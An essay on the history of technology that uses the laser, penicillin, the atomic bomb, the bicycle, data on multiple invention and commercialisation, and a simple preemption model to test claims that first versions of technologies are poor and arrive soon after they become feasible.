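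### What happened after 1960

The ruby laser's pulses delivered much more power than people had envisaged in most earlier discussions, and Townes soon told his students to stop working on continuous infrared lasers and use the ruby laser for experiments instead. By December 1961 ruby lasers had burned holes through steel a tenth of an inch thick, according to Physics Today. By then, Nelson and his colleague Willard Boyle had also built a continuous ruby laser at Bell Labs.

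According to Korzekwa, doctors performed successful laser eye surgery within about eighteen months of Maiman's demonstration. Rangefinders took longer. A rangefinder measures distance by timing a pulse's return from a target, so it needs short, strong pulses. In 1962, engineers at Hughes and in the US Army developed switches that held back a laser's light while energy built up in the crystal, then released it all at once. Laser Focus World's *Ruby laser outlasts its glory days* describes commercial rangefinders from 1965 that could measure up to 10,000 metres on a clear day. The Army had a hand-held model in service by the mid-1970s.

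The brightest artificial light also became brighter much faster after the laser. Korzekwa says that its intensity, meaning power per unit of area, doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and then every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser. However, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives a doubling time of four months for the first fifteen years and a year over roughly five decades. Over fifteen years, intensity would grow about a billionfold if it doubled every six months and about 35 trillionfold if it doubled every four.

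Either figure means very rapid progress, but Korzekwa estimated or inferred many of the underlying numbers, and no other researcher checked them. The first laser's jump in intensity equaled no more than ten years' progress at the earlier rate. The big jump came in 1943, when scientists on the atomic bomb project used explosives to make argon gas flash. Most laser builders were also not aiming for intensity, which is a poor guide to whether a beam is steady enough to carry telephone calls.

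### The wait for optical fibre

Bell Labs wanted lasers for communication from the start, because light can carry far more information than radio waves. AT&T's patent lawyers at first refused to patent the idea, saying that light had never mattered to communications. They must have relented within a year, since the company filed an application before Schawlow and Townes submitted their paper in August 1958.

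In September 1960, Nelson's team sent laser pulses 25 miles between two sites in New Jersey and detected them in full daylight. But a telephone network can't depend on clear weather. Rosenberg argues that the laser was of no particular use for telephone calls without optical fibre, thin strands of glass that guide light. Fibre existed in the early 1960s, but not in a form that could carry calls over useful distances. AT&T began field trials of fibre in the mid-1970s, and the first transatlantic fibre cable opened in 1988. It could carry 40,000 conversations at once, about 290 times as many as the best transatlantic cable of 1966.

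Telephone systems needed small, cheap semiconductor lasers as well as fibre. The first semiconductor lasers, in 1962, worked only in pulses and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Poor lasers therefore contributed, along with poor glass, to the 28-year gap between Maiman's laser and the transatlantic cable.

Still, even an excellent laser would have been nearly worthless to a telephone company in 1960. A new technology can have little practical value because something it depends on does not exist yet, which is not evidence that it performs badly. Korzekwa's phrase "very low practical value" covers both missing dependencies and poor performance, but the quality claim is only about performance.

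### Demonstration and release

Maiman's device seems to have been a laboratory demonstration that nobody tried to sell. By March 1962 customers could buy a helium-neon laser for about $8,000. It gave a continuous beam of invisible infrared light, and sales jumped when a red version appeared six months later. But even the infrared version was far better than Maiman's device, which had no discernible beam. The laser therefore supports the claim that new technologies barely work when they are first demonstrated, but it gives little evidence that they barely work when first released.

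The poor demonstration still helped other laboratories by showing them that ruby worked. Nelson phoned a photographic dealer in Manhattan and ordered a flash lamp on the day he read the news, or soon after. His team copied the device shown in press photographs, which was larger than the one Maiman had used in May, and had a working laser by 1 August. Sorokin and Stevenson at IBM abandoned their complicated crystal shapes, had new crystals cut into rods, bought flash lamps and had their first laser working by Thanksgiving.

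## Penicillin and the atomic bomb in the Second World War

The American government put great effort into both penicillin and the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Korzekwa counts penicillin among his poor first versions, because the first apparatus for purifying it did not make enough to save the first patient. The bomb is his clearest exception. Penicillin took more than twelve years from its discovery to reach that patient, while the bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. If first versions were poor mainly because their makers rushed, we would expect the bomb to have been the worse of the two.

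### Why penicillin took so long

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, returned from holiday to find that a mould had got into one of his dishes of bacteria and cleared the area around it. He grew the mould in broth, and the broth killed many of the bacteria that cause common infections. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) recalled that it was the first antiseptic he had tested that did more harm to bacteria than to white blood cells. All the earlier ones could, at some strength, destroy the white blood cells while leaving bacteria to grow.

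But penicillin broke down easily, and neither Fleming's assistants nor a team that included the biochemist Harold Raistrick could purify it. Fleming rarely had active penicillin and a suitable patient at the same time. He used it mainly in the laboratory, to kill unwanted bacteria so that he could isolate others.

Hardly anyone else was interested in penicillin. By the early 1930s, researchers had largely given up looking for chemicals that would cure infections without harming the patient (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). The sulfa drugs, which reached the market later in the decade, changed their minds. Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, then came across Fleming's paper.

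Korzekwa blames the delay mostly on scepticism and disagreement about penicillin's properties, and says that Fleming insisted it was suitable only for surface infections. In his lecture, however, Fleming says he had been convinced that doctors would one day use penicillin to treat infections, once somebody had concentrated and stabilised it. But he gave the lecture after winning the prize, and according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his 1929 paper mentioned medical uses only in passing.

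Penicillin could probably have come sooner. Chain's supervisor, Howard Florey, assembled a team that began work in earnest in 1939 and had protected mice from a deadly infection by 1940. They grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. Norman Heatley, another biochemist, extracted the penicillin by moving it from the broth into a solvent and then back into water. Chemists in 1930 seem to have been capable of all this. But the team removed the remaining impurities with a technique that chemists had only recently discovered, and Raistrick, a professor of biochemistry, had tried to isolate penicillin and failed.

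Work at a yeast company in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, suggests how far a team could get with Fleming's paper alone. Gaynes quotes the company's director as saying that Fleming's paper was the only publication they had when they started in 1943. They found a productive mould and made an active extract from it, but they isolated the drug only after a colleague smuggled them a Swiss article on the Allies' methods. They may also have heard that the Allies had succeeded, which would have greatly encouraged them. So penicillin was probably late, but by less than the full decade.

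### The first patient

On 12 February 1941 the Oxford team gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman with huge abscesses on his face and in his lungs. According to the University of Oxford's *75 years of penicillin in people*, his temperature fell within a day and the infection began to heal. The team recovered penicillin from his urine to use again, but ran out after five days. He died on 15 March, though other patients did better.

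The drug itself worked well, so penicillin supports the quality claim only if we judge the apparatus that made it, as Korzekwa does. Before Alexander was treated, Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, had successfully treated newborn babies' eye infections with penicillin in 1930 (Henry, 2019, *Etymologia*). Those infections presumably needed far less of the drug than Alexander's did. If Paine's treatment counts as the first version, that version was useful for a narrow purpose, and hardly anyone took it up.

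### From one patient to mass production

British companies were too busy with the war to make penicillin on a large scale, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers fed the mould on corn-steep liquor, a by-product of starch-making, and got ten times as much penicillin. They also wanted to grow mould throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of the broth. Fleming's strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged, so they searched for other strains and found the most productive one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria fruit market. Manufacturers then had to work out how to blow sterile air through the tanks without filling them with foam.

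Some of this know-how was old. According to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make acids for food and drink, and Pfizer had made citric acid from a mould since 1919.

By March 1942 American manufacturers had made enough penicillin to treat one patient. The American Chemical Society gives national output as 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and over 6,800 billion in 1945. By 1949 output was 133,229 billion units, about 6,300 times the 1943 figure, and the price of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to less than ten cents.

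The war explains much of this speed. Sampat (2022), in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation*, writes that the government's wartime research office generally put time ahead of money and backed rival approaches when nobody knew which would work. For penicillin, it spent more on chemical synthesis, which failed during the war, than on the successful approach of growing it.

Rivalry between companies seems to have slowed work on penicillin. They were reluctant to share their manufacturing methods, and Albert Elder, who ran the government's production programme, later said that progress would have been faster if information had been exchanged freely. But resources mattered more than rivalry. Researchers in occupied France also had Fleming's mould, but by the end of the war they had made only enough penicillin for about 30 patients.

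Wounded American servicemen began to receive penicillin in 1943, and American pharmacies had it from March 1945. As with the telegraph cable and the laser, the public got a much better version than the one first demonstrated.

### Why the first atomic bombs worked

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium, the atom releases more neutrons, and these split more atoms. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bomb therefore needs more than a certain amount of metal, called the critical mass. The designers had to assemble it very quickly, because the metal starts to blow itself apart as soon as it heats up.

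The scientists at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, first planned to use a gun that fired one piece of metal into another. According to the US Department of Energy's *Testing the Bomb*, they did not intend to test it because uranium-235 and plutonium were scarce and they were confident enough that the gun would work. The first full trial of the uranium bomb was its use against Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

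In July 1944 the scientists concluded that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium. They turned to implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it passes the critical point. This was much harder, and they were not willing to rely on it untested. The test, called Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT (20 kilotons). American airmen dropped a bomb of much the same design on Nagasaki 24 days later.

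Korzekwa notes that the scientists' forecasts of the yield varied widely and that some expected the device to fail entirely. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a trial two days before Trinity, using a model without plutonium, seemed to show that the implosion would be too slow. The physicist Hans Bethe recalculated and concluded that it would be fast enough.

According to Korzekwa, the bomb succeeded because the project had to produce a useful weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. The government was also the main funder and the only customer. A device too weak to use in war would have been worth little to the US Army, and news of it might have helped an enemy. By contrast, Maiman could succeed by publishing a change in a spectrum, and Alcock and Brown could win their prize with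 an aeroplane that carried only the two of them.

The government could afford to keep paying until it had a weapon. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, gives two estimates of the project's cost, $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. About 90% of the higher figure went on building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium.

The atomic bomb is an exception to this pattern only if the bomb itself, rather than nuclear energy, is treated as the technology. The first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in December 1942, produced about half a watt, making it a very poor first version of a nuclear energy source.

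### The weak test that Los Alamos considered

Korzekwa thinks that without its constraints the project would probably have built at least one test device first, most likely one useless as a weapon. It nearly built one anyway. In December 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested testing implosion with too little plutonium for a proper explosion, inside a steel box ten feet across. The nuclear blast would be negligible compared with the conventional explosives, and afterwards the scientists could wash the plutonium off the walls and reuse it. In January General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, reluctantly agreed to a small test on condition that they could recover the plutonium.

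Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, soon argued for a full-scale test, because its results would be easier to predict. The laboratory still obtained a 214-ton steel container, code-named Jumbo, to save the plutonium if the explosion fizzled. In March 1945 the planners decided not to use it. Plutonium was arriving faster than they had expected, so they could risk losing some. They also feared that a partial explosion would hurl pieces of Jumbo great distances, and the container would have spoiled the measurements even if the test succeeded.

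This only partly supports Korzekwa's explanation. Scarcity was a reason not to test the gun-type bomb, as the explanation implies, but it was also why Groves wanted a weak test of the plutonium bomb. The scientists chose a full-strength test partly because plutonium had become less scarce. Several of their other reasons would have applied in peacetime too.

### Whether a feeble bomb was possible

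Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the physics of chain reactions made it hard for the first bombs to be worse than later ones except in cost. On his view, designers could not save money by making a bomb weaker or less reliable, and there was no weak version to build first.

A weak nuclear explosion is hard to produce deliberately because the chain reaction grows so quickly. If each generation of splitting atoms is twice as large as the one before, a reaction that stops ten generations early releases only about 1/2¹⁰, or a thousandth, as much energy. That would turn 20 kilotons into 20 tons. But each generation lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the reaction would have to stop only about a ten-millionth of a second early. In February 1944 the Los Alamos physicist Norman Ramsey proposed a small test that limited the number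 of generations in this way. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, it was uncertain how this could be done.

Weak explosions were possible, though. The designers of Jumbo worried about blasts of 100 to 300 tons, around 1% of what Trinity released. The physical limit was closer to a minimum cost than a minimum blast size, because even a weak bomb needs enough uranium or plutonium for a chain reaction, and most of the project's money went on making those metals. By contrast, the Oxford team could cheaply make the small amount of penicillin needed to save a mouse.

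A second physical reason has less to do with chain reactions. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) points out that even the least energetic nuclear materials hold about a thousand times as much energy by weight as the most energetic chemical ones, with nothing in between. This is the case where a single step of progress is so large that the first success is easily good enough to use. Grace also estimates that the best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, so a 20-kiloton bomb weighed between four and five tons. If it had fizzled and released only 20 tons, it would have been absurdly expensive but still more than four times as powerful as its own weight in TNT.

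I find no reason in the physics to expect a weak bomb to be cheap. But the scientists could have run a weak test, and a peacetime project short of plutonium might well have done so.

### How good the first bombs were

The first atomic bombs were an unimpressive way to buy explosive power. AI Impacts uses an anecdotal figure of $25 million a bomb, or $335 million in 2014 dollars, which is about $16,750 per ton of TNT replaced. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, also in 2014 dollars. Dividing the whole cost of the project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs, because the price of TNT excludes the casing and other parts.

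Cost per person killed may also be a better measure than explosive power. Christiano tentatively estimates that, by this measure, the atomic bombs dropped in the war were about as cost-effective as firebombing, even with the project's development costs included. He asks readers to correct his numbers.

Each bomb was dropped from a single aeroplane and destroyed much of a city. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second, although historians dispute how much the bombs contributed. They might have been less decisive against a country with strong air defences. Some of Christiano's commenters argue that the bombers of the late 1940s were slow and easy to shoot down, and one says the United States had barely a dozen bombs in 1948, most of them unusable.

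The first bombs were also primitive compared with later ones. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, and over a thousand times better than the best of 1945. Korzekwa says that within ten years engineers had built an artillery shell with a yield of 15 kilotons, three-quarters of Trinity's. The Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba of 1961 released 50 megatons, 2,500 times as much as Trinity. The first version of a technology can therefore be powerful enough to use and still leave enormous room for improvement.

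### When a first version can be strong

The bomb suggests that a first version is likely to be strong when:

- the people paying for it want something they can use, and a bare demonstration is worth little to them;
- they provide enough money and time to reach that level before the first full trial;
- a weak version would cost nearly as much as a strong one;
- the makers can learn enough from calculations and tests of parts to do without a weak version of the whole.

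An observer can judge all of these conditions before the first trial, so the list can be tested. It would be evidence against the list if a project met every condition and still produced a feeble first version, or if projects that met none often produced strong ones.

| First demonstration | Backers needed a usable result | Enough money and time | Weak version nearly as costly | Could learn enough from parts | Result |
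|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic cable, 1858 | Yes | No | No | Largely, but the company hurried | Poor |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | No | For the crossing only | No | Partly | Fast, but carried almost nothing |
| Ruby laser, 1960 | No | For a demonstration only | No | Partly | Poor |
| Oxford penicillin, 1941 | Yes | No | No | Partly, from mice | Effective, but ran out |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |

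Only the bomb meets all four conditions, so these cases cannot show which conditions matter most. The list also came from the bomb, so it needs to be tested on other technologies, perhaps including the state-funded AI project that Korzekwa thinks could repeat the exception. The 1866 telegraph cable suggests that a weak version need not be expensive for developers to skip it, since a thinner cable would have cost less and the company still laid a good one, though its engineers had an earlier failure to learn from.

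Los Alamos and the first cable company were both in a great hurry, so haste is not on the list. But the cable company had far less money than Brunel reportedly thought the job needed, while the government would keep funding Los Alamos until the bomb was ready.

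## The bicycle and other inventions that came later than they could have

The bicycle may have arrived centuries later than it could have, compared with probably several years for penicillin. It required no scientific discovery, and the German inventor Karl von Drais built its earliest recognisable ancestor out of wood and iron in 1817. Jason Crawford (2019), who writes about the history of technology, asked why nobody had built one much earlier, though he has since changed his mind about how puzzling the delay is.

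### From the running machine to the safety bicycle

Inventors had long wanted human-powered vehicles. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage whose driver pulled on a loop of rope geared to the wheels. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam published another four-wheeled design, in which one person steered while a second stepped up and down on treadles. Some later inventors built their machines. One reached six miles an hour in 1774, and another went about twelve miles, from Paris to Versailles. Crawford presumes that these vehicles came to nothing because they were too large and heavy.

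Drais also began with four wheels, in 1813. Four years later he put two wheels in line, with a seat between them and a front wheel that steered. His "running machine" had no pedals, so the rider pushed off the ground with his feet and coasted. According to IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way*, Drais covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. The machine became a fad in 1818 and 1819 and then fell out of favour, apparently because riders could hurt themselves and annoyed pedestrians.

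Pedals took decades more. Their earliest claimed use is from 1839, but the first certain examples come from France in the 1860s. Makers fixed the pedals directly to the front wheel, so each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once. A wheel of diameter *D* rolls forward by π*D* per turn. On a one-metre wheel, a rider who turns the pedals once a second travels 3.1 metres a second, or about 11 kilometres an hour. To go faster, the rider must pedal faster or get a bigger wheel.

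Around 1870 makers chose the bigger wheel. On a penny-farthing with a front wheel 1.5 metres across, turning the pedals once a second gives about 17 kilometres an hour. The big wheel also absorbed bumps, but the rider sat so high that a sudden stop could pitch him over the front. A chain makes the same speed possible with small wheels. If it turns a 70-centimetre wheel three times for each turn of the pedals, the bicycle moves 6.6 metres, compared with 4.7 on the penny-farthing. John Starley produced the first commercially successful "safety bicycle" with a chain in 1885, and John Dunlop introduced inflatable tyres in 1888.

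The running machine was therefore late and, in most ways, poor. Drais built it from wood and iron, which builders had used for centuries, so the delay had not given it better parts. It was fast on a good road, but it was heavy and clumsy, and there were few good roads.

### Explanations for the delay

Crawford found several popular explanations weak. Bad roads don't explain much, since people could ride on dirt, and roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists campaigned for better ones. Horses don't explain much either, since a bicycle was cheaper to buy and needed no food. Drais had started work on the problem before the bad harvests of 1816, when horses starved, though some people think he was responding to them.

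Materials are a better explanation, though much more so for the safety bicycle than for the running machine. Cheap, precise chains and light metal frames probably required nineteenth-century metalworking, and rubber tyres required vulcanised rubber, which dates from 1839. The safety bicycle may have come within a decade or two of becoming feasible. A running machine needed no chain, metal frame or rubber tyres, and a good carpenter could perhaps have built one in the 1300s, when Europe already had clockmakers.

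Crawford suggests that nobody tried to build a bicycle earlier because inventors copied the horse and carriage when they should have copied the horse and rider. Some of his readers thought it was not obvious that a two-wheeled vehicle would balance. He was unconvinced, because people had learned to balance on canoes and horses. But unlike a bicycle, a canoe or a horse stays upright when it is still.

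Demand was also low. Peasants had little money, aristocrats had carriages, and most early cyclists rode for fun. Few people had time to experiment, though Drais did because his job was undemanding. In 2019 Crawford concluded that the deepest causes were economic and cultural: societies had little to spare for invention, and people rarely thought to try it.

In a later essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Crawford writes that the bicycle's late arrival no longer surprises him. He now measures the delay from when an invention is both technically possible and can be sold at a price someone will pay. After that he expects a wait of years for recent inventions, decades for those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries for anything earlier. A reader objected that this model can be used to explain away any delay by appealing to social conditions.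 The objection is mostly fair, although a valuable invention that became possible in 1970 and took forty years to appear would still count against the model.

Crawford's model is also about a different question from the timing claim. He counts something as an invention only when it is practical, which excludes prototypes that are too slow or break down too often. By that definition, no invention can have a useless first version, and the running machine may not qualify as an invention. The timing claim is about how soon something appears after it becomes feasible, and by that standard the running machine was very late, which weak demand helps to explain.

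### Other late inventions

The economist Alex Tabarrok called such cases "ideas behind their time" in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010). One of his examples is the randomised clinical trial, which he thinks Aristotle or one of his students could have proposed. Another is the "bullet time" effect in the 1999 film *The Matrix*, which requires only several cameras firing together from different angles.

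The flying shuttle may be the hardest example to reconcile with the timing claim. In 1733 John Kay made weaving faster by adding some wood and string to the loom. Crawford quotes the economic historian Anton Howes, who points out that Kay needed no science or special skill, and that he applied the device to wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Bennet Woodcroft, a nineteenth-century inventor, reckoned that millions of skilled weavers had used the ordinary shuttle for five thousand years without speeding it up. They had an obvious use for a faster shuttle, but hardly any of them can have been looking for a way to make one.

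It is harder to say how common such delays are. In the second part of Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), Tabarrok reports that the technology writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to ask whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. The answer was no for most of them. Powered flight needed a light and powerful engine, which existed from about 1880, so it was feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Stethoscopes, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom came quite late.

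Tabarrok describes the Wrights as only just behind the earliest feasible date, but they were about fifteen years behind. That delay is short compared with Drais's but longer than the wait for penicillin. Whether "most" inventions are prompt depends heavily on how long a delay counts as prompt.

It is also hard to establish when an invention first became possible. In another essay for his website, The Roots of Progress, Crawford argues that anyone who calls an invention late must first rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the missing ingredient. He once thought naval flag signals, which came into use only in the late 1700s, were a clear case of delay, until Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to read the flags. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Almost any invention contains some part that was new at the time, and a historian may assume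 that the part was essential when something cruder would have worked.

A list of past inventions can't include things that are feasible now but that nobody has thought of. These are the strongest counterexamples to the timing claim, and there may be many of them.

### How often people invent the same thing independently

The best evidence that inventions come soon after they become possible is that inventors so often have rivals. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the US patent office with the telephone by a few hours on 14 February 1876. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the term as discoveries that people make independently, often but not necessarily at the same time.

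Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show only that multiple discovery happens. To measure how common it is, researchers also have to count the discoveries that only one person made. When they do, the rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If their projects were half finished on average, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be beaten. The rate for patents is lower still. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million patents from the relevant years.

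Many famous inventions, by contrast, had more than one person working toward them. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In 105 cases (55%), someone other than the inventor had described a plausible mechanism or made a serious attempt, and in 72 (38%), someone else had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831.

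Potter tried to exclude imitators, such as Thomas Hancock, who worked out how to vulcanise rubber after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter had to make many judgement calls, and some of his 105 cases are only descriptions of inventions. For example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

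Both writers think the rates differ mainly because important problems attract more people. This seems right, and it affects how much we can infer about timing from near-ties.

### What a near-tie shows about feasibility

Suppose an invention has become feasible and each team working on it has a 2% chance of success each year. With one team, the average wait is 50 years. With twenty independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the average wait is about three years. Near-ties also become common, because after the first team succeeds, there is a 32% chance that at least one of the other nineteen would succeed within another year.

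So a near-tie is good evidence that many people were trying and that the invention came soon after they started. We can learn little from it about how long the invention had been feasible before that, because the twenty teams would be just as likely to finish close together if they all started a century late.

The laser's builders finished close together in 1960 partly because many of them had started from the same paper, by Schawlow and Townes. If nobody had published it, they might have finished close together years later, and the timing might have looked just as much like proof that the laser had only just become possible.

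Kelly (2010) describes a bolder inference from simultaneous invention, that replaying history would produce much the same technologies in much the same order. Even if that is true, they could all appear later than necessary.

Clancy's discussion of the Cold War provides a more direct test, because a discovery on one side proves it was feasible, at least for people with that side's knowledge. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. When the isolation ended, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and Diaconis found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The United States had plenty of capable mathematicians, but fewer of them worked in the areas where the Soviet Union had built strong schools.

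Accidents are another reason to doubt that every invention appears as soon as it becomes possible. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley argues that the few inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a failed experiment. Nobody can say when another accident like the one that led Fleming to penicillin would have happened.

### From working model to first sale and rapid growth

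Economists and marketing researchers have tried to measure how long products take to reach the market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 product categories using 450 articles and 125 books, many of them written when the products were new. They dated both the first working model or sample and the first sale for 36 categories. These two events correspond closely to demonstration and release.

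Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, examined what happened to 30 consumer and industrial innovations in the United States after their first sale. They argue that sales start low because the first commercial versions are primitive, and take off after other firms enter and improve the product. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, published the dates for 30 such markets.

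The table below also includes an average from *Incubation of an industry*, which draws on Agarwal and Bayus among others, and a UK Energy Research Centre average quoted in The Mind Works' *It takes long from invention to commercialization*. The figures for Golder and Tellis and for Bayus and colleagues are calculated from the dates in their tables.

| Interval | Sample | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Major technological change to first sale (*Incubation of an industry*) | Several industries | 26–28 years on average |
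| First working model to first sale (Golder and Tellis) | 36 consumer product categories | Same year in 26; about 11 years on average in the other 10 |
| First sale to rapid growth (Bayus and colleagues) | 30 markets | 14 years on average; median 10 |
| Invention to widespread commercial use (The Mind Works) | 14 innovations | 39 years on average |

The gap before the first sale is very long when researchers count from some starting points and often zero when they count from others. Golder and Tellis's sample includes light beer, diet cola and frozen dinners, and a firm that can make one good frozen dinner is nearly ready to sell them. More difficult products took longer to go from a working model to the first sale, with colour television taking 25 years and the microwave oven 20.

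A long gap does not by itself refute the timing claim, because a saleable version may not have been feasible sooner. The personal computer does seem to have been delayed, though. According to Bayus and colleagues, it became technologically possible in the 1960s, but nobody sold one until 1974.

Sales before the takeoff were often tiny. In the automobile's first 19 years on the American market, average annual sales were 0.3% of their later peak. Sales this low could mean that early cars were bad, or that they were good but very expensive. Agarwal and Bayus tested their explanation by comparing takeoff times with prices and the number of firms entering the market, which are only indirect evidence about quality. They concluded that new firms mattered more than falling prices. Golder and Tellis had emphasised prices in a 1997 study, and Bayus and colleagues later found that prices and the entry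 of firms affect each other.

Products seem to be taking off faster. The fifteen markets that opened by 1941 took 19 years on average to take off, and the fifteen that opened from 1946 onwards took nine. But some of this difference must be an artefact, because the sample leaves out recent products that were slow to take off. Electric blankets took 37 years, and an equally slow product that went on sale in 1984 would not have taken off until 2021, far too late to be included.

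The two datasets give different dates for when some products first went on sale. Golder and Tellis date the first dishwasher to 1900 and the first clothes dryer to 1925, whereas Bayus and colleagues date them to 1915 and 1935. If careful researchers can differ by fifteen years about a first sale, which leaves advertisements and company records, estimates of when something first became feasible could easily be wrong by decades.

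### What happened to the first sellers

Firms often hurry to be first because they expect a lasting advantage, but Golder and Tellis found that few got one. Seventeen of the 36 first sellers (47%) eventually stopped selling under their original brand name, and only four (11%) still led their market. The 36 had an average market share of 10%, counting failures as zero.

Earlier studies had put first sellers' market share at about 30%, but they covered only surviving firms and relied on those firms' own accounts of when they entered the market. In one large database, 52% of firms classed themselves as pioneers. One study wrongly named Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale fourteen years earlier.

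The firms that led each market when it began to grow did much better than the first sellers. They entered 13 years later on average, only 8% failed, and 53% still led. This comparison makes them look better than they were, because Golder and Tellis picked them for having already succeeded. Still, it suggests that a good product and a large investment can make up for a late start.

A first seller can fail for many reasons besides a bad product, but there are signs that quality mattered. Among first sellers of durable goods such as video recorders, 67% failed, compared with 28% for goods that people use up, such as chewing gum. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 categories, reports that first sellers did worse where buyers cared more about quality and where later entrants could use much better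 technology.

A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought 47% overstated the failure rate, because many start-ups disappear when they are sold at a profit. Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, and accept that some of the failures they counted may have made good money.

All these samples have survivor bias, as Korzekwa's probably does, because they leave out any product whose first version was so poor that no market formed. Golder and Tellis also admit that they may have missed an even earlier seller, and that such a firm would probably have failed. Both problems bias the evidence against the two claims about first versions, because they make technologies seem to have come later, and to have worked better at first, than they really did.

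### Where the timing claim holds

The timing claim fits best where several capable teams are already pursuing a goal they know is valuable, as with the telephone, stainless steel, and the laser after 1958. When the last missing part becomes available, somebody is likely to use it within a few years. The claim fits poorly for the running machine and the flying shuttle, whose parts had been available for a very long time and whose inventors had little or no competition.

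Clancy therefore expects the longest delays for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of multiple invention. But he did not compare those inventions with the rest.

Crawford thinks gaps of several decades have mostly disappeared, because laboratories and investors now fund several teams as soon as something looks possible. If so, the timing claim is truer today than it was in 1817. It still depends on somebody noticing that the thing is possible. It is also more reliable for demonstrations than for releases, since a firm can keep a working version to itself, as Google did with its chatbot before OpenAI released one in 2022.

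## Protein structures and the effect of rivalry on quality

A maker with a working version must decide when to release it. More work would improve it, but a rival may finish first and take the reward, which is what economists call preemption. Fear of preemption should make releases both earlier and worse, so it would support both the timing claim and the quality claim. Historical cases are a weak test because nobody can compare the 1858 telegraph cable with the one its company would have laid without hurrying. Protein structures provide a better test because biologists have worked out many thousands of them, often in competition, and measure every result on the same scales.

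### When to stop improving

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a maker works on a project for *m* years before releasing it. Quality starts at zero and follows 1 − e^(−*km*), which climbs quickly at first and then creeps towards 1. The number *k* sets the speed of improvement. A reward that arrives later is worth less, at a discount rate of *r* a year. Rivals finish first at a yearly rate of *h*, and if one does, the maker gets nothing. The expected payoff is

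e^(−(*r*+*h*)*m*) × (1 − e^(−*km*)).

Waiting lowers the left-hand factor and raises the right-hand one. The payoff is highest when the proportional growth rate of quality equals *r* + *h*. For this quality curve, that happens at *m* = ln(1 + *k*/(*r*+*h*))/*k*, when quality is *k*/(*k*+*r*+*h*). The table uses *k* = 1 and *r* = 0.1.

| Rate at which rivals finish first (*h*) | Chance that one does within a year | Best time to release | Quality at release |
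|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.4 years | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8 years | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 1.1 years | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.69 years | 0.50 |

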